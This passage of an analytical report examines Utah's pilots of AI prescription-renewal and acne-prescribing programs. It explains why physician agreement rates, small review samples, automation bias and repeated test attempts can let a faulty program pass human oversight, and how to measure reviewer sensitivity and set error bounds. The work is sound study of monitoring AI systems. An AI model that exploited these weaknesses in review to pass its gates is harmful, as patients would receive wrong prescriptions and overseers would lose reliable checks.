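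Reviewing 250 prescriptions per class still doesn't guarantee a track record for each drug. The class that contains the blood thinners has five medicines, including aspirin and clopidogrel, and those two could account for nearly all of its 250 prescriptions. Even 250 cases without an error wouldn't rule out rare mistakes, since an error that occurs once in 1,000 decisions has about a 78% chance of not appearing in a sample of 250.

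### The four later pilots

Legion Health's program renews psychiatric medicines, such as antidepressants, for patients who already take them. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) reported the agreement in April. A summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives the stages and, unlike Doctronic's contract, the pass marks. Physicians must agree with the program in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. The program may not renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics, and it must hand the patient to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

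The state announced three more pilots in October 2026. August AI's program renews medicines for long-term conditions. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* puts the program's initial list at about 148 drugs, starting with the less risky ones. Expect Fitness's program uses a questionnaire to assign diagnosis codes to women with pelvic floor problems and then drafts exercise plans for them. It does not prescribe drugs.

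Nolla Health's program goes furthest, because it decides on a patient's first prescription. It scores acne severity from photographs of the face taken at five angles, then picks a cream or gel from a short list. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), Zach Boyd, the head of the state's AI office, defended the choice of acne as common and comparatively low-risk. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* puts Nolla's first two stages at 100 and 400 patients, citing the Los Angeles Times.

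The table compares the five designs. A dash means that neither the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* nor Holland & Knight's summary gives the detail.

| Pilot | Review before issue | Review after issue | Sample audit | Reviewers | Who approves each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic (renewals) | First 250 patients; later changed to 250 prescriptions per medication group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | Licensed physicians | The AI office, for the move to the second phase |
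| Legion Health (psychiatric renewals) | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random, monthly; share not in the state's summary | Licensed physicians | Not named in the state's summary |
| Nolla Health (first acne prescriptions) | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, reviewed weekly | At least 10% a month | Two physicians per case at first | The AI office |
| August AI (renewals) | Yes, size — | Yes, size — | — | Licensed prescribers | The AI office |
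| Expect Fitness (exercise plans) | Yes, size — | — | — | Licensed physical therapists | The AI office |

Legion's program could meet its pass marks despite serious errors. More than 98% agreement over 250 requests allows up to four disagreements, and more than 99% over 1,000 allows up to nine. The state's summary doesn't distinguish between kinds of disagreement, so the program would pass the 250-request test even if all four disagreements were over renewals for patients with suicidal thoughts, just as it would if they were over whether to renew for 30 or 90 days.

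Nolla's gate avoids this problem by treating serious errors separately. The program needs only 95% agreement with physicians, and some disagreement is tolerable because doctors may reasonably differ over which cream suits a patient. But it must catch every "hard stop", a case it has to block or escalate, such as a patient who is pregnant, under 18 or severely affected. Prescribing for a patient whom the rules exclude is a clear error, and one is enough to keep the program in its current phase.

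Published accounts of Nolla's first gate do not quite agree. The office says the program proves itself across "hundreds of cases" before physicians start reviewing prescriptions after they are issued, but press reports put the first stage at 100 patients. The gate allows no missed hard stops, so its strictness depends on how many hard-stop cases come up. If five of the first 100 patients should be blocked, the program can pass by handling those five cases correctly.

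The office says that in the Nolla and Expect Fitness pilots, which it calls care pathway pilots, the company must report a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach within 24 hours. The program then stops acting on its own and physicians go back to reviewing everything. Doctronic's original contract has no such automatic return to full review. The pilots' rule depends on somebody noticing the harm, and a patient who has a bad reaction may never connect it with the app.

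### What the state now asks of companies

The office's *Regulatory Relief Process* also sets out general expectations for future healthcare pilots. An applicant submits a short proposal and then a longer one, typically 20 to 50 pages, which outside clinical and technical reviewers read. The applicant also provides a working demonstration so that the office can try to make the product fail. If the product uses generative AI, the applicant must also list the cases it has already tried.

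Once a pilot is running, the company sends data every month and meets the office to discuss it. The office also expects a public report or announcement every quarter. This should give the pilot's current phase, the date of each phase change and the results that triggered it, and a general description of the cases in which a human reviewer disagreed with the program. By the end of the eleventh month, the company submits an annual report on safety and public health benefits, in which it can ask for an extension or a change in the law.

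Publishing the results behind each phase change would fix a weakness of the Defense Department's psychologist project, which had no agreed steps towards independence. If a company publishes the date of a phase change and the figures it used to justify the change, outsiders can at least judge whether the decision was reasonable.

The most useful new demand is that the public report compare how often reviewers disagree with the program to how often human reviewers disagree with each other. Suppose physicians disagree with a program on 4% of renewals. If two physicians reading the same cases also disagree on 4%, the program may just be making choices on which competent doctors differ. If the two physicians disagree on only 1%, the program is making choices that doctors generally would not.

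To get this baseline, a company needs two physicians to judge the same cases without seeing each other's answers, which doubles the work on those cases. Nolla's first stage could supply it with little extra work, because two physicians already review every prescription and the office describes them as independent. Doctronic's contract requires only agreement rates between its program and a physician. A rate of 97% would be hard to interpret, because nobody would know how often two of Doctronic's physicians agree.

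These are still expectations, and only the terms in each agreement are binding. The page sets no minimum number of cases for a phase or maximum error rate. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office adds that a program must ordinarily reach a numerical agreement rate before moving to lighter monitoring, and that it cannot advance if it misses a benchmark. The pass marks for Legion and Nolla fit that description, but Doctronic's signed contract does not.

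### Outside evaluators and other states

Until October 2026, the state's own staff and clinicians it consulted judged proposals. The state has now set up a network of outside evaluators. The first members include Stanford's Clinical Excellence Research Center, Vega Health, Empathic Health, the Coalition for Health AI, Clarion AI Partners and Glacis Technologies. Mark Sendak, who runs Vega Health, told FOX 13 that evaluators will independently assess a product's expected benefit, the ways it could fail and what evidence could change the decision to approve it. The state still makes the final decision on who enters the sandbox.

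The office says that every new proposal will go through these evaluators, and that independent auditing firms and academic health organisations check the care pathway pilots after launch by reading decision logs with patients' identities removed and testing the guardrails. The checks after launch could matter more than the assessment at entry, because the doctors who review Doctronic's renewals work for Doctronic, and the company writes the monthly reports. An outside team reading the same logs might find wrong approvals that the company's reviewers had passed, especially if the team chose the cases itself and did not know the first reviewer's verdict. The state has not said whether evaluators will work that way, and the office still decides whether to reduce review.

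A network of clinicians and a working group of the medical board now also advise the office. The board had complained that nobody consulted it before the Doctronic pilot began. Bill Hamilton, a physician on the board, told FOX 13 that the working group is not a blanket approval of AI pilots. The state has also signed framework agreements with its two largest health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health. Departments there can propose their own pilots, and each will need separate approval.

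Other states have the legal means to make similar agreements. The law firm Hooper Lundy names Arizona, Delaware and Texas as states with active sandboxes, but describes authority over clinical AI there as unsettled. Even with a sandbox law, a state's licensing authority still has to consent to each program. Doctronic was already discussing approvals with several states in January 2026, according to Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026). Many legislatures have meanwhile focused on human providers who use AI. Holland & Knight counts about 40 states with laws on how far providers may use it in clinical care.

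## What agreement between reviewer and system measures

Utah's phase gates depend on reviewers noticing errors, which is also the first premise of the argument for withdrawing review. Most of the gates measure the agreement rate, the share of reviewed decisions in which the physician concurs with the program, but patients' safety depends on the error rate, the share of issued decisions that are wrong whether or not anyone notices. To estimate the error rate from the agreement rate, an operator has to know reviewer sensitivity, the probability that a reviewer recognises a wrong approval when examining it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) requires monthly agreement rates but no measure of sensitivity.

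Suppose a program approves 250 renewals and 5 of them are wrong, an error rate of 2%. The reviewers recognise 60% of wrong approvals. They also object to 5% of sound ones, because doctors differ over such things as whether a patient should have a check-up first. On average, the results look like this:

| | Reviewer agrees | Reviewer objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound approvals | 233 | 12 | 245 |
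| Wrong approvals | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| All approvals | 235 | 15 | 250 |

The agreement rate is about 94%. If all 250 approvals had been sound, the same reviewers would have objected to 12 or 13 of them, and agreement would have been 95%. The five errors add about three objections, but chance alone commonly shifts the number of objections in a batch this size by three or four.

Agreement can rise as reviewers get worse. These reviewers would have agreed with the system 95% of the time if they had missed all five errors, and 93% if they had caught all five. Legion Health's first gate requires more than 98% agreement, so these reviewers would fail even a flawless program, while a dangerous one would pass if its reviewers approved everything without reading it. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reports that doctors agreed with 91% of proposed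 renewals in Doctronic's live pilot. That could mean that every proposed renewal was sound and doctors objected to 9% of them. It could also mean that 15% were wrong, if doctors caught 60% of those and never objected to a sound one.

### Correcting for an imperfect reviewer

Epidemiologists have the same problem with screening tests, which miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), now known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Applied to reviewers, it starts from the fact that objections come from two sources, wrong approvals that reviewers recognise and sound approvals that they reject:

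objection rate = sensitivity × error rate + false-objection rate × (1 − error rate)

Solving for the error rate gives:

error rate = (objection rate − false-objection rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-objection rate)

In the example, that is (6.1% − 5%) ÷ (60% − 5%), or 2%, which is the right answer.

To estimate the error rate, the operator needs to know the two rates on the right-hand side that describe the reviewers. If the operator believes that doctors object to 6% of sound renewals instead of 5%, the estimate drops from 2% to 0.2%, and if it believes the figure is 4%, the estimate rises to nearly 4%. Mistakes about sensitivity have less effect. Assuming 40% instead of 60% gives an estimate of about 3%, and assuming 80% gives about 1.5%.

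Chance adds more uncertainty. Even if both rates were known exactly, these results from 250 cases would be compatible with any error rate from zero to about 7%. If reviewers happened to object to only ten approvals, the formula would give an error rate of minus 1.8%. Analysts usually report such a result as zero, but a reported zero doesn't show that the program made no errors.

The formula also treats all errors as equally easy to spot. A reviewer may catch every duplicate prescription but miss most patients whose kidneys are failing, and an average sensitivity of 60% doesn't show that difference. The correction also changes only the estimated error rate. It doesn't identify the two patients whose bad renewals the reviewers missed, so they still receive the wrong medicine.

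### Seeing the program's answer first

A physician who checks a proposed renewal already knows what the program decided. This makes automation bias more likely, and recent trials with language models show that the bias can affect even doctors who have learned to be careful.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

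Assessors who did not know which group each physician was in scored diagnostic reasoning at an average of 84.9% in the group given unaltered advice and 73.3% in the group given flawed advice. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The averages cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice, so the harm in the flawed cases was probably larger.

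Making doctors commit to an answer first solves only part of the problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 cases where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 65% of the time. Physicians kept it in 8 of 23 cases when they thought a cited source supported the AI's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. The study had no control group that answered twice without AI, so physicians may have changed some answers even without seeing the AI's.

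Those doctors had already reached the right answer and still abandoned it in a third of cases. A physician reviewing renewals may not have formed a view before seeing the program's, so assuming 60% sensitivity is not especially pessimistic. Citations to clinical guidelines could make wrong renewals harder to spot if reviewers take a citation as proof that the guideline fits the patient.

*AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises earlier trials, gives two more reasons for doubt. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. In a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. However, doctors and AI together did not reliably do better than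 the AI alone, as they should have if doctors had caught most of the AI's mistakes and accepted most of its correct answers.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists read cases with and without an image-reading system. Of 5,264 readings with AI, only 12 (0.2%) met the strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. That percentage understates the risk, because the system was wrong in only 120 readings and could mislead a pathologist only in those, which makes the rate one in ten. This is still a much better result than the dermatologists', perhaps because pathologists can look at the tissue themselves. A physician checking a renewal mostly has to rely on the history that the program collected.

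### When errors are rare

Both trials that planted errors in written cases put them in half the cases physicians saw. A live program should be wrong far less often, and people tend to miss things they seldom find, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. People learn to answer "nothing there" sooner when that is nearly always the right answer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

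Other researchers have not always found the effect. In *Prevalence effect in a laboratory environment* (2003), Gur and colleagues found no significant change in how well observers read chest images when the share of abnormal ones varied between 2% and 28%. Fleck and Mitroff repeated the search experiment in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), but let volunteers correct their last answer. The effect largely vanished, and they concluded that many of the misses had occurred because volunteers were used to pressing "no" and did so by mistake. In 2009, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found that letting people correct their answers did not restore performance in harder searches that resembled airport baggage screening.

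The study closest to medical practice is *If you don't find it often, you often don't find it* (2013). Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a clinic's ordinary workload over several months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a test session where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%.

Nobody has shown that the effect is equally large for doctors reading prescription requests, who judge text instead of searching an image. But if it carries over at all, the trials of automation bias make live review look better than it is. Sensitivity would also fall as a program improves, so reviewers would be least reliable when the operator is looking for the last few serious errors.

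### Who the reviewers are and what they can see

Doctronic needs high agreement between its physicians and the program to leave the first phase. This gives the physicians a reason to let a borderline case through, though there is no evidence that they have been lenient. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic itself also supplied the analyses of cases in which its physicians had overruled the program, and classed them all as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk.

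Even an honest analysis of disagreements can't reveal errors that the reviewer missed, because those count as agreements. The Utah Department of Commerce's reply to the state medical board, *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), promises further review of disagreements but doesn't mention rechecking cases where physician and program agree. In the worked example, the state would therefore examine 15 objections, 12 of them to sound renewals, but would not find the two wrong approvals that reviewers let through.

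No reviewer can catch some errors, because the file lacks the fact that makes the renewal wrong. Metformin, a diabetes drug on Doctronic's list, can become unsafe when a patient's kidneys deteriorate. If the blood test showing this is only in a hospital's records and the patient doesn't mention it, the program approves the renewal, and the physician who reads the same file agrees. Reviewer sensitivity for such errors is close to zero, and checking ten times as many renewals in the same way would not raise it.

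Four researchers made this criticism in *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription*, published in JAMA Internal Medicine in August 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) quotes their argument that public documents do not show that Doctronic's program can see laboratory results or physicians' notes, and that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs Utah's medical board, told the Associated Press that he often finds a patient's history or situation has changed after six months (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). The doctor most likely to know about the change may not hear of the renewal. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026) reports that Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their primary care doctors, although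 it sends the data to the national prescription network.

In a May memorandum answering earlier critics on this point, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) accepts that a full health record can reveal recent laboratory values, new diagnoses and drugs that another doctor has stopped. But it argues that ordinary renewals often happen without one. In many practices, a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with little individual review. Telehealth companies renew medicines for patients whose earlier records they usually can't obtain. Utah's pharmacists may dispense an emergency refill of a medicine they have on file without asking the prescriber. Requiring full records would therefore hold Doctronic to a standard that several ordinary ways of getting a refill do not meet.

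The office also considered who would lose access. It cited an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and some of them would have no record to retrieve. It therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment. For patients who decline, it recommended noting the reason rather than refusing the renewal.

This defence of the pilot has some force. Mello notes in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that many long-term prescriptions change little over time, so the missing record will usually contain nothing that matters. The office also says that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is less convincing, because later in the same memorandum the office proposes that patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel have current laboratory values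 on file before some renewals, and that those on the diuretic chlorthalidone have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

Comparing Doctronic's program with ordinary care doesn't solve the measurement problem either, because agreement between the program and a doctor can't show how often both are wrong. The program may be no worse than a busy doctor renewing prescriptions from a queue, if that doctor has as little information as the program does.

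### Doctronic's 500-case study

Before the pilot began, Doctronic's main evidence was a study of agreement between its system and human clinicians. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in 500 consecutive urgent-care telehealth visits in March 2025. The system questioned each patient by text and wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a treatment plan. A clinician then saw the patient by video. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and their treatment plans were compatible in 99.2%.

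The clinicians had received the AI's note before each visit, so their agreement with it may partly reflect its influence. The study used GPT-4, a language model, to classify whether the two notes matched, and the standard for matching plans was loose. In one published example, the AI's note listed a viral sore throat as the leading diagnosis and recommended antibiotics only if a test confirmed strep. The clinician recorded that the patient's daughter had just had strep, which was missing from the AI's note, and decided to treat the patient for strep. GPT-4 classified the two plans as a match.

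The judging model was sometimes too strict as well. A physician reviewed 97 cases in which the model had judged the leading diagnoses to be different, and considered them the same in 36. In the remaining cases, the physician preferred the AI's note in 35 and the clinician's in 9, and could not choose in 17. The physician could tell which notes came from the AI because their style was so uniform. All the authors own shares in Doctronic.

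Hayat and colleagues acknowledge that their main limitation is not having followed patients to see what was really wrong with them, so their findings show "agreement, not accuracy". Doctronic has been less careful elsewhere. In the proposal attached to its Utah contract, the company cites the study as showing the "accuracy" of its model, and its *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians* claims "accuracy matching that of experienced human physicians".

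Even a perfect study of these visits would provide little evidence about renewals. The most common conditions were sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis, from which patients often recover even if the diagnosis is wrong. Renewing a prescription requires judging whether a drug that someone has taken for years is still safe for them, which may depend on a kidney test or a recent hospital stay. Yet Managed Healthcare Executive reports that the results impressed Utah's Department of Commerce and convinced Doctronic's founders that their system could handle renewals.

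### Measuring what reviewers miss

Hayat and colleagues recommend testing clinicians who have not seen the AI's note, and the same idea works for renewals. A second physician reads the patient's answers and prescription history without seeing the program's decision or the first reviewer's, and decides whether to renew. At the pace of the Portuguese doctors in the timing study, 250 cases would take about eight hours. The second physician has to read cases on which the first reviewer and the program agreed, because the errors the first reviewer missed are among them. If the second physician finds only half the errors the first one found, both are probably missing others. But the program still took the history, so both physicians will lack the answer to any question it did not ask.

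Blind double reading also shows how often physicians disagree with each other, which Utah now expects companies to report. That baseline helps to estimate the false-objection rate, which strongly affects the Rogan–Gladen correction. But comparing it directly with the program's disagreement rate can mislead. Suppose two physicians with the error rates in the worked example read all 250 approvals separately. They would disagree with each other on about 10% of cases, while each would disagree with the program on only 6%. The program would look more dependable than another physician despite its five wrong approvals, because it approved every case in the sample and only the physician could object, whereas either of two physicians can object. The gap shrinks if physicians tend to object to the same borderline cases. Someone therefore has to decide who was right in each disputed case, preferably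 with the full record.

Planted errors measure sensitivity directly. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and recording whether screeners react. A prescribing service could mix invented patients with known problems into the review queue and block their prescriptions from reaching a pharmacy. If reviewers caught 30 of 50 planted errors, their sensitivity to errors of that kind would probably lie between 45% and 74%. Putting all 50 into a batch of 250 real approvals would make errors far more common than usual and might sharpen reviewers' attention, so it is better to spread them over months. The result depends on whether the planted errors are as hard to spot as the program's real errors.

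Operators can try to raise sensitivity as well as measure it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 physicians judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green rating of each recommendation, averaged from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The rating can help only if the other models detect the mistake, and a green rating on a wrong renewal might make a reviewer more likely to accept it.

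None of these methods finds errors that depend on facts outside the file. To find them, a physician would have to decide each case twice, first from the information the program had and then from the patient's full health record. Utah's recommendation on records could supply the cases, since some patients would agree to share theirs. The number of decisions that changed would give a first estimate of how often the missing information matters. That estimate might be too low for patients who declined, especially those with no regular doctor, whose problems are less likely to be on record anywhere.

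## What a review phase can show about the error rate

The second premise of the argument for withdrawal is that the reviewers saw enough cases. Even reviewers who catch every error can judge only the cases that reach them. To test this premise separately, suppose that the doctors at the hypothetical renewal service recognise every wrong approval and have found none in the 250 approvals they have read.

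### What a clean record rules out

If a program errs with probability p on each case, it gets n cases in a row right with probability (1 − p)^n. At the invented service's rate of one serious error in 1,000 decisions, the chance of 250 cases without a serious error is 0.999^250, or 78%.

The upper confidence bound comes from running this calculation backwards. The analyst looks for the error rate at which a clean record would have been only 5% likely:

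(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a review of 250 cases finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.2%. At any higher rate, a review of that size would find at least one error more than 95% of the time.

The bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in 1983 in *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for samples of more than 30 and urged surgeons to remember it whenever a report lists no complications.

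| Clean cases | Highest error rate still compatible (95%) | Chance of missing an error that strikes 1 case in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 29% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | practically none |

Doctronic's first two phases cover 1,250 patients. Even if all of those renewals were sound, the program could still be wrong as often as about once in 420 decisions. To show an error rate below 1 in 10,000, the invented service would have to review every decision for 30 months, and its doctors would spend about 960 hours on the reviews.

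These figures are the best case. The contract between the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic counts patients "processed through the system", which could include patients whose requests the program refused or escalated. Those cases can't contain a wrong approval, so they provide no evidence about how often the program approves wrongly. If the program approved 200 of the first 250 requests, the bound would rise to 1.5%.

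The formula also depends on the reviewed cases resembling later ones. The office's May memorandum acknowledges an unknown self-selection bias among the pilot's users. The first people to try an AI prescriber may be younger and healthier than later users, and their clean record would be weak evidence of the error rate for patients such as an 80-year-old on nine drugs.

Cases also need to be independent of each other, and often they aren't. *The prevalence and nature of prescribing and monitoring errors in English general practice* (Avery, Ghaleb and colleagues, 2013) aimed to measure an error rate of about 8% to within 1.6 percentage points. About 1,100 prescriptions would have been enough if they were independent, but prescriptions from the same practice tend to share the same faults, which raised the required number to 3,750. A renewal program has a similar problem when one patient renews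 four medicines, because all four decisions rest on the same history.

### When reviewers find a few errors

Most review phases turn up something. The standard method for that case is the Clopper–Pearson or "exact" bound, which two statisticians published in 1934. It applies the same reasoning to k errors: the bound is the error rate at which k or fewer errors in n cases would have been only 5% likely. In symbols, it is the p that solves

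Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summing from i = 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. With no errors, this reduces to the earlier formula. With one error in 250 cases, the observed rate is 0.4% and the bound is 1.9%.

Legion Health's first gate requires more than 98% agreement over 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. If all four were real errors, the observed error rate would be 1.6%, with a one-sided 95% upper confidence bound of 3.6%. Passing the gate therefore doesn't guarantee an error rate below 2%, and a program that errs in 3% of cases would still pass about one time in eight.

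An operator with few or no observed errors should use the exact bound, because a simpler formula found in many textbooks fails badly in that case. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, gives a version of the simpler formula for large samples, in which the margin of error is proportional to the square root of the observed failure rate. If the observed rate is zero, the margin is also zero, and ten cases without an error would seem to prove that the system never errs.

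### What pooling hides

All of these bounds apply to the average error rate across the mix of cases the reviewers saw. If Doctronic's first 250 patients each renewed one of the 192 listed medicines, and all the medicines were equally popular, any given medicine would have a 27% chance of never coming up, so about 52 would go unreviewed. Uneven demand would raise that number. Reviewing one renewal of a drug and finding no error is little better than reviewing none, because the drug's error rate could still be as high as 95%.

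This matters more because safe renewal requires different things for different drugs, so a program that handles one drug well can't be relied on to handle the others. For the blood thinner apixaban, the office's memorandum proposes asking about black stools, unusual bruising and new painkillers. For the steroid prednisone, it proposes banning automatic renewal of short, tapering courses, because the patient is supposed to stop taking the drug.

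Suppose prednisone makes up 1 in 200 renewals and the program gets one in five of those wrong. If it makes no other errors, its overall error rate is 1 in 1,000, and a sample of 250 mixed cases has a 78% chance of containing no errors. No doctor would accept a 20% error rate for patients on prednisone, even though the average looks tolerable.

Utah's amended rule requires 250 filled prescriptions in each group of medicines, which makes a fault limited to one drug easier to find, but the review can still miss it. If rivaroxaban made up 20 of the 250 blood-thinner prescriptions and reviewers found no errors, its error rate could still be as high as 14%. Showing a rate below 1% for every drug separately would take 299 error-free prescriptions each, or about 57,000 in all, which would be hard to justify for low-risk products such as vitamin E.

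A more practical approach is to pool cases only where a fault would affect them all alike. Any pill bottle can be misread, so all 250 cases count as evidence about label reading. Only patients on drugs that cause bleeding can provide evidence about bleeding risk, and doctors could keep reviewing those renewals after the safer drugs have moved to the next stage.

The reviewed cases will then contain a larger share of high-risk drugs than ordinary traffic does. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* describes how to correct for this by sorting the cases into classes and weighting each class by how often it will occur in service. If reviewers find 5 errors in 125 high-risk renewals and none in 125 others, the raw error rate is 2%. If high-risk drugs make up a tenth of requests in service, the expected rate there is 0.4%. Patients on high-risk drugs still face a 4% rate, so an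 operator should publish both the 0.4% and the 4% figures. Weighting can't estimate the error rate for a class with no reviewed cases.

### Writing a gate with numbers

A gate needs a maximum tolerable error rate for each level of severity, and the regulator should set these rates before anyone sees the results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise advises operators to match human oversight to the risk and reversibility of each action. A service might tolerate a trivial error, such as a 30-day supply where 90 days would have been better, in one decision in 50, but a serious error in only one in 1,000.

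That choice depends partly on a judgement about what would happen to patients otherwise. The office's memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with people not taking their medicines as prescribed. If an automated service gets medicines to people who would have gone without, a regulator can reasonably accept more errors from it. But the regulator should write down the higher rate it accepts, because without a stated number the operator can decide afterwards what was acceptable.

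Once the tolerable error rate is fixed, the sample size depends on two risks, that a dangerous program passes by chance and that a safe one fails by chance. The table shows both risks for three possible gates, assuming the dangerous program makes a serious error once in 1,000 decisions and the safe one once in 10,000.

| Gate for serious errors | Dangerous program passes | Safe program fails |
|---|---|---|
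| None in 250 cases | 78% | 2% |
| None in 3,000 cases | 5% | 26% |
| At most one in 4,750 cases | 5% | 8% |

The 250-case test passes almost every program. Requiring 3,000 cases without an error stops most dangerous programs, but it also fails a quarter of safe ones, and the company would be tempted to dismiss the failure. Allowing one error in a larger sample fails fewer safe programs and stops at least as many dangerous ones. At the invented service, this would take nearly five months of full review, compared with about a week for the 250-case test.

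The program also has to stay the same while reviewers test it. *READY or Not* (2026), a method for deciding whether a company can deploy an AI agent, makes this an explicit step. Its worked example is a check for kidney injury in patients injected with dye for a scan. Developers first use one set of cases to choose the cheapest rule for when a person must step in, subject to limits on risk. They then freeze the rule and test it on cases they didn't use to choose it. Without separate test cases, developers can tune a rule until it fits the original ones, and a good score then shows only that the rule fits those cases.

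Keeping the program unchanged during live review is hard, because a company that finds a bad renewal in week three should fix the program immediately. But the corrected program is a new version, and the earlier error-free cases count towards its record only if the change could not have affected them.

### Repeating a phase until it passes

The 5% risk in these calculations applies to a single attempt. A program that errs in 1.2% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing a gate that requires 250 cases without an error. If the company may start another batch after each failure, the chance of passing at least once rises to 23% within five attempts and 40% within ten. Five batches together would contain a dozen or so errors in 1,250 cases, even though the successful batch contains none. Doctronic's contract does not say how often the company may repeat a phase or whether cases from a failed attempt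 still count.

*The Digital Apprentice* tests an agent for promotion on separate windows of consecutive outputs, with a threshold for the share that a person had to correct. Keeping the windows separate prevents one lucky run from counting twice. Each window still gives the agent another chance to pass, so the operator has to limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter with each one.

Checking the results as they come in causes the same problem. Utah's office receives figures every month, and a company could ask to move to the next phase as soon as the figures look good. An ordinary 95% bound is valid only if the sample size was fixed in advance. If people can stop whenever the bound falls below the target, they will tend to stop when the observed error rate is low by chance.

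Statisticians have developed "anytime-valid" methods, which stay valid however often people check the results. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses one that works like a series of bets. In a simplified version for the renewal service, a gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the program makes serious errors at least once in 1,000 decisions. Each clean case multiplies the money by 1.0005, and each serious error roughly halves it. If the claim is true, the bets lose money or break even on average, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The service can therefore check the total after every case and reduce review once it reaches $20.

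A program with no errors would reach that point after about 6,000 cases, and each error would add about 1,400 more. This phase is longer than the fixed gate of 4,750 cases, but an error no longer forces the company to start again or drop the failed batch from its record.

Li and colleagues use this method to estimate how likely the next case is to reveal a kind of failure that nobody has seen before. They build on an estimate by the statistician I. J. Good, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of cases. If reviewers of 250 renewals found three kinds of error, once each, the chance that the next renewal would show a new kind is about 3/250, or 1.2%. If all three errors were the same kind, the estimate would be zero, because nothing suggests that other kinds exist.

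This measure suits a developer who fixes each fault as it appears. On records of real coding sessions with AI agents, the method gave tighter bounds than two simpler methods based on Good's estimate, including one that isn't valid when results are checked repeatedly. But the measure leaves out known faults that the developer hasn't fixed, and those harm patients too. A prescribing gate would need a limit on both kinds of fault.

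### Does earlier testing count?

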